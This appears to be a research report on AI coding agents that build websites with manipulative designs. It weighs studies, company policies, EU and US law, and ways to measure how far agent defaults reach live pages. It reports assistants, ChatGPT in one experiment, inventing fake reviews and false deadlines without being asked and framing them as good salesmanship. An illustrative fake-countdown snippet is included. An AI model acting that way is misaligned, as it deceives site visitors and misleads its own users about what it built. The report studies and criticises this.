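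The average score was 0.75, which the researchers describe as roughly a quarter of the statements not being fully implemented. The true share could be as high as half, because partly implemented statements earned half a point. Claude scored highest, at 0.87, and Firebase Studio lowest, at 0.53. On tasks that depended mainly on how the interface behaved, the average was 0.66.

The tools also left out functions that a request implied but didn't name. The behaviour tasks called for 16 such functions, based on principles such as preventing errors and letting users reverse an action. ChatGPT implemented six; Claude, v0 and Bolt implemented one each; and Firebase Studio implemented none. The tools had to work without ready-made components, which may have made these functions harder to build. A missing function can also be a form of deceptive design, for example if the yoga studio's page lets people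 join but has no working way to leave.

A missing function is harder to see than a clumsy layout, and the researchers argue that non-experts are the least able to find it. They didn't test this on users. Their results show that owners can't safely rely on the descriptions, but they don't show how many owners do.

In the shoe-shop experiment, ChatGPT often described its pressure tactics accurately but presented them as good salesmanship. Even an owner who read the whole explanation could keep a false deadline because ChatGPT recommended it, or believe that members can cancel when they can't.

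### An open database and a countdown clock

To remove an unwanted feature, an owner has to notice it, object to it and get the agent to take it out properly. A missing database rule usually goes unfixed because the owner never notices it. Deng and colleagues found a live, vibe-coded healthcare platform whose broken access control exposed a large volume of customer information.

Programmers can also overlook invisible faults, as in the password experiments. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 developers each wrote code for an encrypted connection and a Google login, using GitHub Copilot for only one of the two tasks. The researchers told them that security would count, but only two deliberately mentioned it in their prompts to Copilot, and none of the 44 produced a fully secure solution to either task. Among those using Copilot, one participant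 recognised that their connection code was insecure, and two recognised that their login code was.

One of the two who did ask about security received advice on storing login data safely, then finished without following it. The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases in which the code could have used outdated encryption, but only 42% of those in which the code didn't check that it had reached the right server. A request can therefore be enough to get an invisible fault fixed, but it doesn't guarantee a fix.

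A countdown clock is much easier to notice. The agent could add one to the studio's page like this:

```html
<p>Half-price offer ends in <span id="clock">600</span> seconds</p>
<script>
  let left = 600;
  setInterval(() => {
    if (left > 0) left = left - 1;
    document.getElementById("clock").textContent = left;
  }, 1000);
</script>
```

The clock starts at ten minutes whenever somebody opens the page, and nothing in the code ends the offer. The owner will see the clock in the preview and, unlike a visitor, knows whether the half-price offer really has a deadline. If nothing else differed, owners should be less likely to keep the clock than to leave the missing rule unfixed, because the clock is visible.

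But the clock may also earn money. An open database doesn't benefit the owner, so anyone who finds out about it has no reason to leave it open. An owner who asked for more sign-ups has a reason to keep the clock, and the agent has presented it as the way to get them. This makes owners more likely to keep the clock, possibly by enough to cancel out the effect of its visibility. Builders are probably also more likely to add a clock themselves than to leave a database open themselves.

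The two problems need different remedies. When a scan finds the open database, the owner learns something new, and most owners will probably act on it. An owner who is warned that the clock is misleading may already know. Having the agent leave out the clock by default could work better, if few owners then ask for one.

Builders may be least likely to keep the pop-up that won't close. They could be more likely to keep a pre-ticked newsletter box than the clock, because the box is visible but easy to overlook and brings in subscribers without getting in the owner's way. An invented testimonial is also visible, and the owner of a new studio must know that it is false, but some of the shoe-shop participants left false reviews in place without objecting.

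All of these comparisons are inferences. No published study seems to have tracked how many manipulative features from an agent's first draft remain in the live product. Researchers also haven't measured whether a feature's visibility or its profitability has more effect on whether owners keep it.

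## What do assistant makers' policies and the law say about manipulative design?

An owner who is happy with a false countdown clock won't ask the agent to remove it, and the studio's visitors can't. The company that makes the assistant could still train or instruct it to build something fairer, and the law could make the clock too risky to keep.

### What the model makers have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level rules and messages, instructions from the developer (a business that builds a product on the model), instructions from the user, and finally guidelines, which apply unless something in the conversation indicates otherwise. If the yoga studio's owner uses an app-building service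 that runs on an OpenAI model, the service is the developer and the owner is the user. The studio's visitors have no rank because they are not part of the conversation.

OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A fake countdown clock on thousands of websites is arguably manipulation at scale. But the same sentence also mentions eroding participation in civic processes, so OpenAI was probably thinking more of propaganda than of sales pages. The promise also appears in an overview meant mainly for human readers, not among the direct instructions to the model.

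The fixed rules may help more, since they require models to avoid breaking the law. They could rule out an invented testimonial, which is illegal in the EU and the United States. The newsletter box is harder to judge because its legality depends on where the visitors live, which a short prompt may not reveal.

OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom, partly because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. But competition does little to protect the studio's visitors, because someone who joined a mailing list through a checkbox they never noticed is unlikely to know which service built the page, let alone take their business elsewhere.

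Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values over strict rules, and acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from third parties, whose interests Claude should still take into account. One of its standards of professional conduct is not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of whoever Claude is working for. That standard fits the studio's visitors quite well and clearly covers a fake review, but Claude would have to judge for itself whether a ticked box in plain view deceives anyone. Critics writing for Lawfare complain that the constitution leaves its implications for developers and end users "thinly specified", and visitors to a website that Claude has built are further removed from Claude than either group.

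The companies also bind their customers to usage policies. OpenAI bars people from using its services to manipulate or deceive others. Anthropic prohibits fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, Google bans scams and other deceptive actions, and Microsoft has similar rules for its AI services. These policies mainly address customers who set out to deceive. An owner who types "get more people to sign up" hasn't broken any of them, even if the assistant responds with a fake review that the owner would not have been allowed to request.

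OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, but according to the Spec's October 2025 text, the models in use don't yet fully follow it. Measurements of how models behave would therefore be more informative than statements of principle. None of these companies seems to have published how often its models put deceptive designs into the websites they build, and the available rates come from outside researchers such as Chen and colleagues.

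App-building services have the most direct control, because OpenAI's scheme ranks their standing instructions above the owner's. They don't seem to have used it to prevent manipulative design. Ye and colleagues found no safeguard against dark patterns in the three services they tested, and Replit's Missions leaves such limits to the owner. Anthropic's published advice on front-end design aims to make pages look less generic, which doesn't prevent manipulative features such as pre-ticked boxes.

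### When the builder wants to sell hard

The studio's owner is allowed to market aggressively, for example with a huge red button or a half-price month that really does end on Friday. An assistant that objected would be a nuisance, and she would soon switch to another. She also carries most of the legal risk and may have good reasons she hasn't typed into the chat. OpenAI makes most of its own instructions easy to override because it wants to avoid being paternalistic. If the owner explicitly asks for something lawful, that seems a good enough reason to build it.

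What it means to follow the owner's wishes is much less clear when she asked only for more sign-ups. In the shoe-shop experiment, ChatGPT wrote fake reviews in response to requests that didn't mention reviews. The assistant chose this way of meeting the participants' goal, so appealing to the user's wishes does little to justify it.

A warning would leave the decision with the owner, but it would do little to stop owners who know that a review is fake and don't mind. People would also learn to skip the warnings if the assistant warned about every bright button. It might do better to ask a question that only the owner can answer, such as "When does the offer end?" The agent could then set an accurate countdown, or leave it out if there is no deadline.

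Makers could instead give their assistants an honest default that the owner can change. The assistant would leave the newsletter box unticked unless the owner asked for it to be ticked. That request would take one sentence, and the default would protect visitors to sites whose owners never thought about the box. Invented reviews would need a firmer rule, because an owner's request doesn't make them lawful.

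Somebody has to decide what counts as honest, and that is difficult. If the default followed the broad definition in the shop study, the agent would avoid any button that stood out, and owners would reasonably complain about dull pages. A narrower default could rule out false claims, preselected choices and pop-ups that won't close. Few owners could object to that on principle, though some would still regret losing sign-ups.

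The default's rank would matter too. In OpenAI's scheme, hints in the context can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. A model could treat "get more people to sign up" as a hint that the owner would like the box ticked. An honest default should therefore be at the user level, because otherwise the requests most likely to produce manipulative pages would also switch it off.

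Anthropic's preference for judgement helps here because a model that understands the studio's situation can treat a real deadline differently from a false one. But Anthropic also accepts that clear rules make more sense when people could exploit the lack of them. A business that profits from fake reviews has a reason to try to persuade the model to write them. A flat rule against inventing customers would be harder to argue with and much easier for outsiders to test.

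### European law in December 2026

The best-known EU ban on deceptive design doesn't apply to the studio. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but it covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and the studio's own website isn't one. Platforms run by companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt too. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 also leaves out practices that fall under the EU's main consumer law or its privacy law, the GDPR.

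The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers traders of every type, including those outside the EU that target consumers there, so a studio in California that sells online classes to people in Spain has to comply. The directive bans falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, and a later amendment banned fake customer reviews. Assistants produced both features in the experiments, and both would already be illegal in a real European shop.

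An owner can't avoid liability by explaining that the agent wrote the page. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a travel agency whose brochure promised exclusive access to certain hotels. The agency had contracts guaranteeing exclusivity and had checked with the hotels, but the hotels had also given rooms to a competitor. The court held that a misleading claim is an unfair practice even if the trader took proper care. An owner who publishes an invented testimonial without reading it has a weaker excuse than the agency had.

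On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the existing bans and adds rules, including some on dark patterns. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but isn't restricted to platforms. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, authorities would consider the size of a business only when setting a penalty, so the studio would have to comply.

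The proposal also has a blacklist of ten dark patterns. Dolejš's examples include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) says the scarcity ban would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out, so true ones would presumably remain legal. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) adds fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. None of these examples mentions pre-ticked newsletter boxes, but the general ban could cover them.

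The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover offline practices too. A coding agent whose model was trained before an addition could keep producing the newly banned design until the model's maker or the app-building service updated the agent's instructions.

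Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 of the proposal covers AI agents that consumers use to make contracts, such as a shopping assistant that reorders household supplies. If a merchant paid for a suggestion, the assistant would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. These rules would apply to a shopping assistant that books a class at the studio, but not to the agent that built the studio's booking page.

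None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread cross-border infringements. It would be unlikely to target a single yoga studio, and it might never treat a design shared by thousands of small websites as a single case.

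### American law

The United States has no general statute on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and on narrower rules. One rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones. Another requires online sellers to get informed consent before charging for a subscription and to provide a simple way to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

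California's privacy law is more explicit. It defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a person's choice, and it doesn't recognise agreement obtained that way as consent. The business's intention is a factor but isn't decisive, which is close to Gray and colleagues' definition. However, the law applies only to businesses that have more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households in certain ways, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It almost certainly doesn't cover the yoga studio.

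### A ticked box in a small shop

Suppose the studio also sells yoga mats online. The owner asked an agent for a contact form and a checkout, and the agent put a ticked newsletter box on both. The owner published the pages without noticing. Whether the box is lawful depends on who fills in the form:

| Who fills in the form | Rule for marketing emails | Effect of the ticked box |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the EU who asks for the class timetable | The studio needs consent first | Doesn't count as consent, so the emails are unlawful |
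| Someone in the EU who buys a mat | The studio may advertise similar products if refusing is easy | Probably lawful if the customer can easily untick it |
| Someone in the United States | The studio may send emails until the person opts out | Usually lawful |

The first row follows from the GDPR, which rules out pre-ticked boxes as consent. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019 in a case about a German lottery website that had ticked the cookie box in advance. The second row is an exception for existing customers. Few yoga teachers will know these rules. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes Europe's digital rules as increasingly burdensome, particularly for smaller businesses. *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by the law firm RPC, lists pre-ticked boxes among the designs that businesses should check for, but small studio owners don't typically read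 legal briefings.

If the emails are unlawful, the studio's owner is legally responsible for them. The GDPR places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the studio, because it collects addresses to promote its classes. The GDPR also requires the studio to use privacy-friendly default settings, but only encourages software makers to keep privacy in mind.

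Regulators and campaigners have also held website operators responsible for other ready-made tools they use. noyb directed its complaints about OneTrust's banners at the websites that used them. In May 2025 California's privacy agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because a banner from an outside supplier had stopped people from opting out for 40 days. The agency rejected the idea that a business can blame its supplier.

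A case against the toolmaker would be harder to make. The app-building service would share responsibility under the GDPR if it used the studio's mailing list for its own marketing, but writing the form doesn't make it a user of the data. Consumer law offers a slightly better argument. The 2005 directive covers anyone acting on behalf of a trader, and the proposed Article 10 mentions "designing" an interface as well as operating one. A lawyer could argue that an agent's maker acts on the studio's behalf and designs its interface. No court seems to have decided this for an AI coding tool, and the maker would reply that it sold software to the studio and nothing to the studio's visitors.

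New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not unwanted newsletters.

The FTC once pursued a toolmaker over something similar. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive people, because its review generator invented specific details that the customer hadn't supplied. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the generator. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A coding agent that adds an unrequested testimonial goes further than Rytr did, since Rytr's customers had asked for a review. But the cancelled order suggests that the current FTC would be reluctant to bring such a case.

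The owner could try to recover a fine from the app-building service, but success would depend on their contract. Lovable already holds customers responsible for protecting the data in their own apps, including through database rules, so it is unlikely to accept the blame for a newsletter box. The owner therefore bears the legal risk despite being the person least able to spot the problem. The company faces little legal pressure to change the default, although it could do so for every studio at once.

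## How strongly are agent defaults likely to shape what ships?

Suppose an app-building service changes its agent to leave newsletter boxes unticked. The effect on published pages depends on how often builders keep the agent's default and how often they add pre-ticked boxes themselves. A short formula combines these two rates.

Let *d* be the share of first drafts with a ticked box, counting only drafts that somebody goes on to publish. Owners keep the box in a fraction *r* of those drafts, which is retention. In the other drafts, the owner adds a ticked box with probability *a*, which is builder addition. The share of published pages with a ticked box is then:

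$$S = d\,r + (1-d)\,a = a + d\,(r-a)$$

In the second version of the formula, changing *d* changes *S* by *r* − *a* times as much, so pass-through equals *r* − *a*. A default matters most when owners keep what they get and wouldn't have asked for it themselves. If *r* and *a* are equal, the default makes no difference, because a draft without the box is just as likely to end up with one.

The term "pass-through" comes from economics. Stolper, in *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes*, uses it for how much fuel taxes raise the price drivers pay, which depends on supply, demand and competition. Weyl and Fabinger, in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, analyse what determines it when competition is imperfect. For a ticked box, pass-through depends on the agent and on what owners notice and want.

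In the test of a list of 12 human values, the share of shop components with deceptive design fell from 54% to 39% with the list. That drop could be due to chance, but for this worked example we assume that it is real and that a service adopts the list. Nobody has measured *r* or *a* for these designs, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.9 for *r* and two assumed values for *a*.

| Assumed builder addition | Published share before | Published share after | Drop | Pass-through |
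|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 41.2% | 12.0 points | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 67.0% | 59.5% | 7.5 points | 0.5 |

If owners seldom add deceptive designs themselves, most of the improvement in the drafts reaches visitors. If owners add a deceptive design to 40% of the drafts that lack one, half of the improvement disappears.

A retention of 0.9 applies to components with at least one deceptive design, so retention for a single feature, such as a countdown clock, could be quite a bit lower. For example, if a component has two deceptive designs and each has an independent 70% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 91%.

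### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats *r* and *a* as fixed, but they can change with the default. Suppose half of studio owners want a countdown clock and the other half would never publish one. The agent guesses correctly from each owner's prompt and adds clocks only for those who want them. Everybody keeps their first draft, so retention is 1, builder addition is 0 and pass-through appears to be 1. But if the agent stopped adding clocks, the owners who wanted one would ask for it, and half the published pages would still have one, so the true pass-through is 0. Figures from ordinary use can therefore exaggerate a default's influence, because they don't separate the effect of the default from the agent's guesses about what the owner wants.

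If agents stopped adding clocks, owners might also ask for fewer over time, because they get ideas from other websites and would see fewer clocks there. The long-run effect of a new default could then be larger than its effect in the first few months.

How much of an agent's code remains also depends on when somebody checks. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* examined 215 open-source projects and found that human developers made most of the later changes to agents' code. A yoga studio rarely has a developer who returns to its code, so a box ticked by default that is still there at publication may stay for years.

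The most serious problem is that an agent can add features after the first draft. In the shoe-shop experiment, six of the 20 first versions contained deceptive design, and all 20 third versions did. Retention of "any deceptive design" was therefore 100%, but the 14 pages that started without it all gained it too. Pass-through from the first draft, the difference between those two rates, was zero. That would suggest that ChatGPT's habits didn't matter, even though ChatGPT had chosen the features.

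These additions don't belong in *a*, which covers what the builder wanted. The business goals in *Deception at Scale*, the larger of the two shop-component studies, included "Maximize conversion rate". An owner who types that has asked for more customers, and the agent has thought of the clock. The agent's own later additions need a separate term, *g*:

$$S = d\,r + (1-d)\,(a+g)$$

If *a* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.3, with the same *d* and *r* as before, the published share is again 67.0%. A new model that lowers *d* from 0.54 to 0.39 and *g* from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the share to 53.4%. That drop of 13.6 points is nearly twice the 7.5-point drop in the table, where owners made all the additions. A service that changed only its agent's first drafts could miss much of the benefit.

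### Does the evidence from security carry over?

Judging by the audit of live apps, builders almost never add security flaws of their own. The effect of an agent's defaults on whether a flaw ships is therefore roughly equal to the rate at which builders leave the agent's flaws in place. That rate is probably high, because builders can't see the flaws.

Agent defaults probably have less influence on whether published software includes manipulative design, because owners who dislike a countdown clock can see it and have it removed, and owners who want the extra customers can request one.

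But an owner can want more sales without thinking of a false deadline, or of shaming visitors who decline an offer. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) describes a crawl of about 11,000 online shops by Mathur and colleagues, which gives some idea of how often sellers thought of such tactics before agents. The crawl found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types, so the average type appeared on at most about 1% of the shops. Activity messages appeared on 2.3%, even though several companies sold ready-made versions.

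Those shops had a strong incentive to push sales, so this is some evidence that *a* is low for any one pattern. It isn't conclusive, because the crawl largely missed visual tricks and asking an agent for a pattern is easier than shopping for an add-on. An owner is also more likely to add at least one manipulative design of any type than to add a particular type.

Non-experts may also be less inclined to change what the agent produces. Fawzy and colleagues found that non-developers were less likely than novices or professionals to give the AI detailed context such as examples or files, which leaves more for the agent to decide. Shin and colleagues argue that cognitive overload and overreliance encourage people without design training to accept the model's default rather than keep revising. They infer this from the literature rather than measuring it, but it fits the behavior of the students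 who mostly tested whether their budgeting app worked.

The profit motive affects how often owners keep a clock as well as how often they add one. Suppose that owners with nothing to sell keep 70% of the clocks they get and add one to 5% of the other pages, while owners who want sales keep 90% and add one to 25%. Pass-through (*r* − *a*) is 0.65 for both groups, so the agent's default makes the same difference to each, even though the second group publishes many more clocks. Wanting sales lowers pass-through only if it raises the addition rate *a* by more than it raises the retention rate *r*, and retention has little room to rise if it is already high.

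Pass-through for a typical manipulative feature, such as a countdown clock, is probably around 0.5, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.8. That is lower than for an open database, but high enough that changing the default would matter. This rough estimate is based on defaults in other fields. Preselecting an answer on a form had an average pass-through of 0.27, but people filling in a form can see the question, whereas nobody asks the owner whether to have a countdown clock. Android's block on unencrypted traffic had a pass-through of 0.54 to 0.58, even though it broke some apps and gave their developers an immediate reason to override it. Leaving out a countdown clock breaks nothing, so it doesn't give owners that reason to override the default.

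### Which features are most likely to get through?

Features vary widely around the average of 0.5. The values in this table are guesses for a studio owner who wants more sign-ups, based on how visible each feature is, whether it could earn money and how people reacted in the experiments. The order of the features is more reliable than the exact values.

| Feature of the first draft | Retention | Builder addition | Pass-through | Main reason |
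|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members can't delete their accounts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Owners rarely test how to leave |
| Newsletter box starts out ticked | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Easy to overlook, and it brings in subscribers |
| Shaming text on the button for declining | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Few owners would think of it |
| Invented testimonial | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Owners know that it is false, but some don't mind |
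| Countdown clock that restarts | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Familiar from other shops and possibly profitable |
| Bright "Join now" beside a plain "No thanks" | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Many owners would ask for it anyway |
| Pop-up that won't close | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | It annoys the owner during testing |

The bright button and the pop-up have the same pass-through for opposite reasons. Owners would brighten many of the buttons themselves if the agent stopped doing it, and they already remove most of the pop-ups. If half of all first drafts had each feature, about 83% of published pages would have the bright button and only 18% would have the pop-up.

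The clock's pass-through is the hardest to estimate. If half the owners who didn't get a clock asked for one, it would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. The figure for account deletion is more certain, because an owner would have to think to test it and then take the trouble to remove a working feature.

### What would the owner have published without an agent?

Pass-through compares one agent default with another. It can't show whether agents have made the web more manipulative, because that depends on what their users would have published without agents.

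Without AI coding assistants, some non-experts would have published nothing. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed most strongly that vibe coding let them build software they couldn't have built otherwise, with a median answer of 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for professionals. And 46.3% of non-developers said they never coded any other way. But a yoga teacher who can't code could have used a website template, hired a freelancer or taken bookings through a social network. Only about a third of the non-developers used vibe coding for web or mobile apps, which means many of their answers are about small scripts and hobby projects.

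Whether agents' defaults look better or worse than a template's can depend on whether we compare the share of pages affected or the number. Suppose that, without an agent, 40 of 100 studio owners would publish a page from a template, and 20 of those pages would have a pre-ticked newsletter box. With an agent, all 100 publish, and 30 of their pages have one. The share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number has risen from 20 to 30. An owner who would have used the template may now treat visitors more fairly. The 60 additional websites expose some visitors to ticked boxes that wouldn't otherwise exist, but they also let visitors book classes.

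The older tools ranged from fairly compliant cookie banners to add-ons for faking sales, so an agent could be better or worse than the tool it replaces. It could make a studio's page more manipulative if it replaces a decent template, or improve the page of a shop owner who would otherwise have installed Sales Pop.

### How much do these designs affect visitors?

Even if most websites had a manipulative feature, it might barely change what visitors do. The best-known measurement of how much such features matter is by Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, then varied how hard it was to decline. About 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people who saw mild dark patterns and 42% of those who saw aggressive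 ones. The aggressive designs also made people angry, while the mild ones mostly didn't, so a studio has a stronger commercial reason to avoid aggressive designs than mild ones.

Later experiments came closer to real shopping. Sin, Harris and colleagues, in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, found that every dark pattern they tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, but the shop was hypothetical. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, built a fictitious trading platform where people who wanted a financial product had to pay for it immediately. They tested shaming text, buttons that made one option more prominent, and obstacles to declining or leaving. The designs changed people's decisions, but the effect was smaller once they had to enter payment details. A pre-ticked newsletter box needs no further action, so it probably works better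 than a countdown clock above a paid class.

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to the tricks, but Zac and colleagues found little difference by income or education. If Zac and colleagues are right, a studio can't assume that its well-educated customers will see through the tricks.

#### Bright buttons and hidden options

The most common deceptive designs in AI-generated shop components may be among the least effective. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a browser extension to vary the cookie banners that Americans saw on thousands of real websites. With a neutral banner, 61% accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing. Greying out the other options raised acceptance by less than 2%, and moving "accept" to the top raised it by at most 3.8%. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click had a larger effect, reducing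 rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and 17.8% when the researchers sent people to particular websites.

This field experiment supports the designers who denied that a difference in colour was a dark pattern. It also suggests that a count of dark patterns made up mostly of bright buttons is a poor measure of harm. A bright button could have more influence when an offer is unfamiliar, though, because people see cookie banners every day and may have settled habits.

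Many participants simply closed the cookie banner, and 52.2% of participants wrongly believed that closing it rejected cookies. Most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance. A pre-ticked newsletter box also takes effect if the visitor leaves it alone, and some visitors may submit the form believing they haven't subscribed.

#### When a design works but does no harm

A design can change behaviour by helping people find what they want, so a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show harm. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues measured harm separately from help in an experiment with 7,430 people in six European countries. They asked each person how much data protection was worth to them, then offered a choice between two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which shared their data. The discount was always €2.50 less than the person's own valuation,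 so anyone who took it had chosen against their stated preference.

Even with a neutral page, 38% of people did so. Dark patterns raised the share to 47%, and the most effective one, which hid the data terms behind further clicks, added 12 percentage points. Asking people to confirm their choice didn't help. In a second experiment, where the researchers assigned each person a value for data protection, hiding information raised the share of bad choices from 36% to 79%.

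The second experiment also tested two versions of a page with emotional wording and a coloured button. Bad choices rose by 18 points when the page promoted the worse package and fell by 15 when it promoted the better one. Both versions would score the same on a count of manipulative features, although one of them helped people. The studio's bright "Book your first class" button could likewise help a visitor who wants a class and can't find the timetable.

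Multiplying how common a design is by its effect on each visitor gives a rough estimate of its overall influence. Suppose that 60% of studio websites have a bright button that changes the choices of 2 in 100 visitors, and 10% hide their terms, which changes the choices of 12 in 100. Each design then affects 1.2 in every 100 visitors across all the websites. The shares of websites are invented, but the effects are close to those that Farronato and colleagues and Bogliacino and colleagues measured. Hidden terms probably still do more harm, because the 12 people chose against their own preferences, while some of those who clicked the bright button may be happy that they did.

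Hidden terms and missing exits are better defaults for a service to change first than bright buttons. Owners are unlikely to notice or ask for hidden terms or missing exits, so they would probably publish a better default unchanged. The experiments also suggest that visitors would benefit more from these changes than from changes to the buttons.

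## How could the effect be measured?

Nobody has followed manipulative features from agents' drafts to live websites, so the estimate that about half of a change in first drafts reaches published pages comes from research on forms and phone apps. Four study designs could replace parts of that guess with measurements.

| Design | What researchers would compare | What it would estimate |
|---|---|---|
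| Repeated audits | Agents' drafts for the same requests, month after month | How often agents add a feature, and when that changes |
| Randomised trial | Websites from builders whose agents have different system prompts | The effect of a default on what ships |
| Commit histories | Early and live versions of the same app | Retention, and how many features arrive later |
| Before-and-after comparison | Websites built before and after a default changes, alongside websites built with unchanged tools | The effect of a real change on the wider web |

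### Sending the same requests every month

Repeated audits are the cheapest of these designs. Every month, researchers send a fixed list of requests, such as "build a sign-up page for my yoga studio", to several app-building services and label the pages that come back. They should test the services rather than the models behind them, because each service adds its own instructions. They should also save the code and screenshots so that someone with a stricter definition of deceptive design can relabel the pages later. Each new batch should include some pages from earlier months, so that researchers can tell whether the raters have changed how they label the same page.

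Lin has proposed an audit of this type, though so far only as a single round, and it has no results yet. It would cover three tools: a coding agent such as Cursor, an interface generator such as v0 and an app builder for novices such as Framer AI. Each tool would produce 50 designs under each of four prompt conditions, for a total of 600. The neutral condition comes close to measuring the assistant default. The business-oriented condition uses a request for a design "optimized for conversion and user retention" to measure a goal-driven default. The creative condition uses a request for something futuristic. The adversarial condition uses a request for a cancellation process that is as difficult as possible, so it tests whether a tool will carry out a bad request and reveals little about defaults.

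Lin's example prompts also differ in the type of page requested. The neutral prompt is for a subscription upgrade, the creative one for an account page and the adversarial one for a cancellation process. *Deception at Scale* found that some parts of an online shop contain far more deceptive design than others, so a difference between Lin's conditions could come from the type of page instead of the wording. Requesting the same pages under every condition would solve this.

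Fifty designs per condition is also a small number. If the true rate of deceptive design is 50%, an audit of 50 designs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such audits has a margin of about 20 points. A monthly audit of that size could easily miss a 15-point improvement. Running 50 different prompts once each would be more informative than running one prompt 50 times, because in the test of Figma Make, Lovable and v0, a given prompt tended to produce a dark pattern nearly every time or not at all.

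Lin plans to rank the tools by their total severity scores. These invented results show two problems with that:

| Audit | Designs | Mild patterns (1 point) | Critical patterns (5 points) | Total score | Score per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 50 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Tool B | 50 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Tool B, larger audit | 200 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0.1 |

Tool A's five shaming buttons score the same as Tool B's one hidden subscription, although most people would rather see five such buttons than pay for something they didn't want. Tool B's score also quadruples in the larger audit, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Lin's plan avoids this by requesting the same number of designs from every tool, but scores from a repeat audit with more designs wouldn't be comparable with the originals. Dividing each score by the number of designs fixes that. Arithmetic can't fix the problem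 of mild and severe patterns receiving equal scores, so researchers should publish the number of patterns at each severity level next to any score.

Audits should also continue past the first version. In the shoe-shop experiment, most of the manipulative features appeared after participants asked for more sales, so an audit could follow each initial request with two scripted ones, such as "get more people to sign up".

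The main weakness of audits is that they measure what agents offer in response to researchers' requests, and nobody publishes the resulting pages. If real site owners mostly ask for timetables and contact forms while the researchers mostly ask for discount banners, the audit will overestimate how much manipulative design the agents produce.

### Giving builders different agents

A randomised trial would show what happens to the drafts. Researchers would recruit people who can't code but have something they want to publish, such as a yoga teacher who needs a website. They would randomly give each person's agent either the service's usual system prompt or the same prompt with the list of 12 human values from *Deception at Scale* added. Participants would build and revise their websites however they like, then publish them. The researchers would save every first draft and visit the live websites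 a month later.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar in skill, taste and desire for sales. If their published websites differ by more than chance would explain, the system prompt caused the difference. The pass-through is that difference divided by the difference between the groups' first drafts. Agents' predictions about which owners want a countdown clock distort figures from ordinary use, but not this one.

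The system prompt stays in place while the owner revises the page, so it affects what the agent adds later as well as the first draft. A third group, whose agents get the new prompt only for the first draft, would separate the two effects.

#### How many builders?

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

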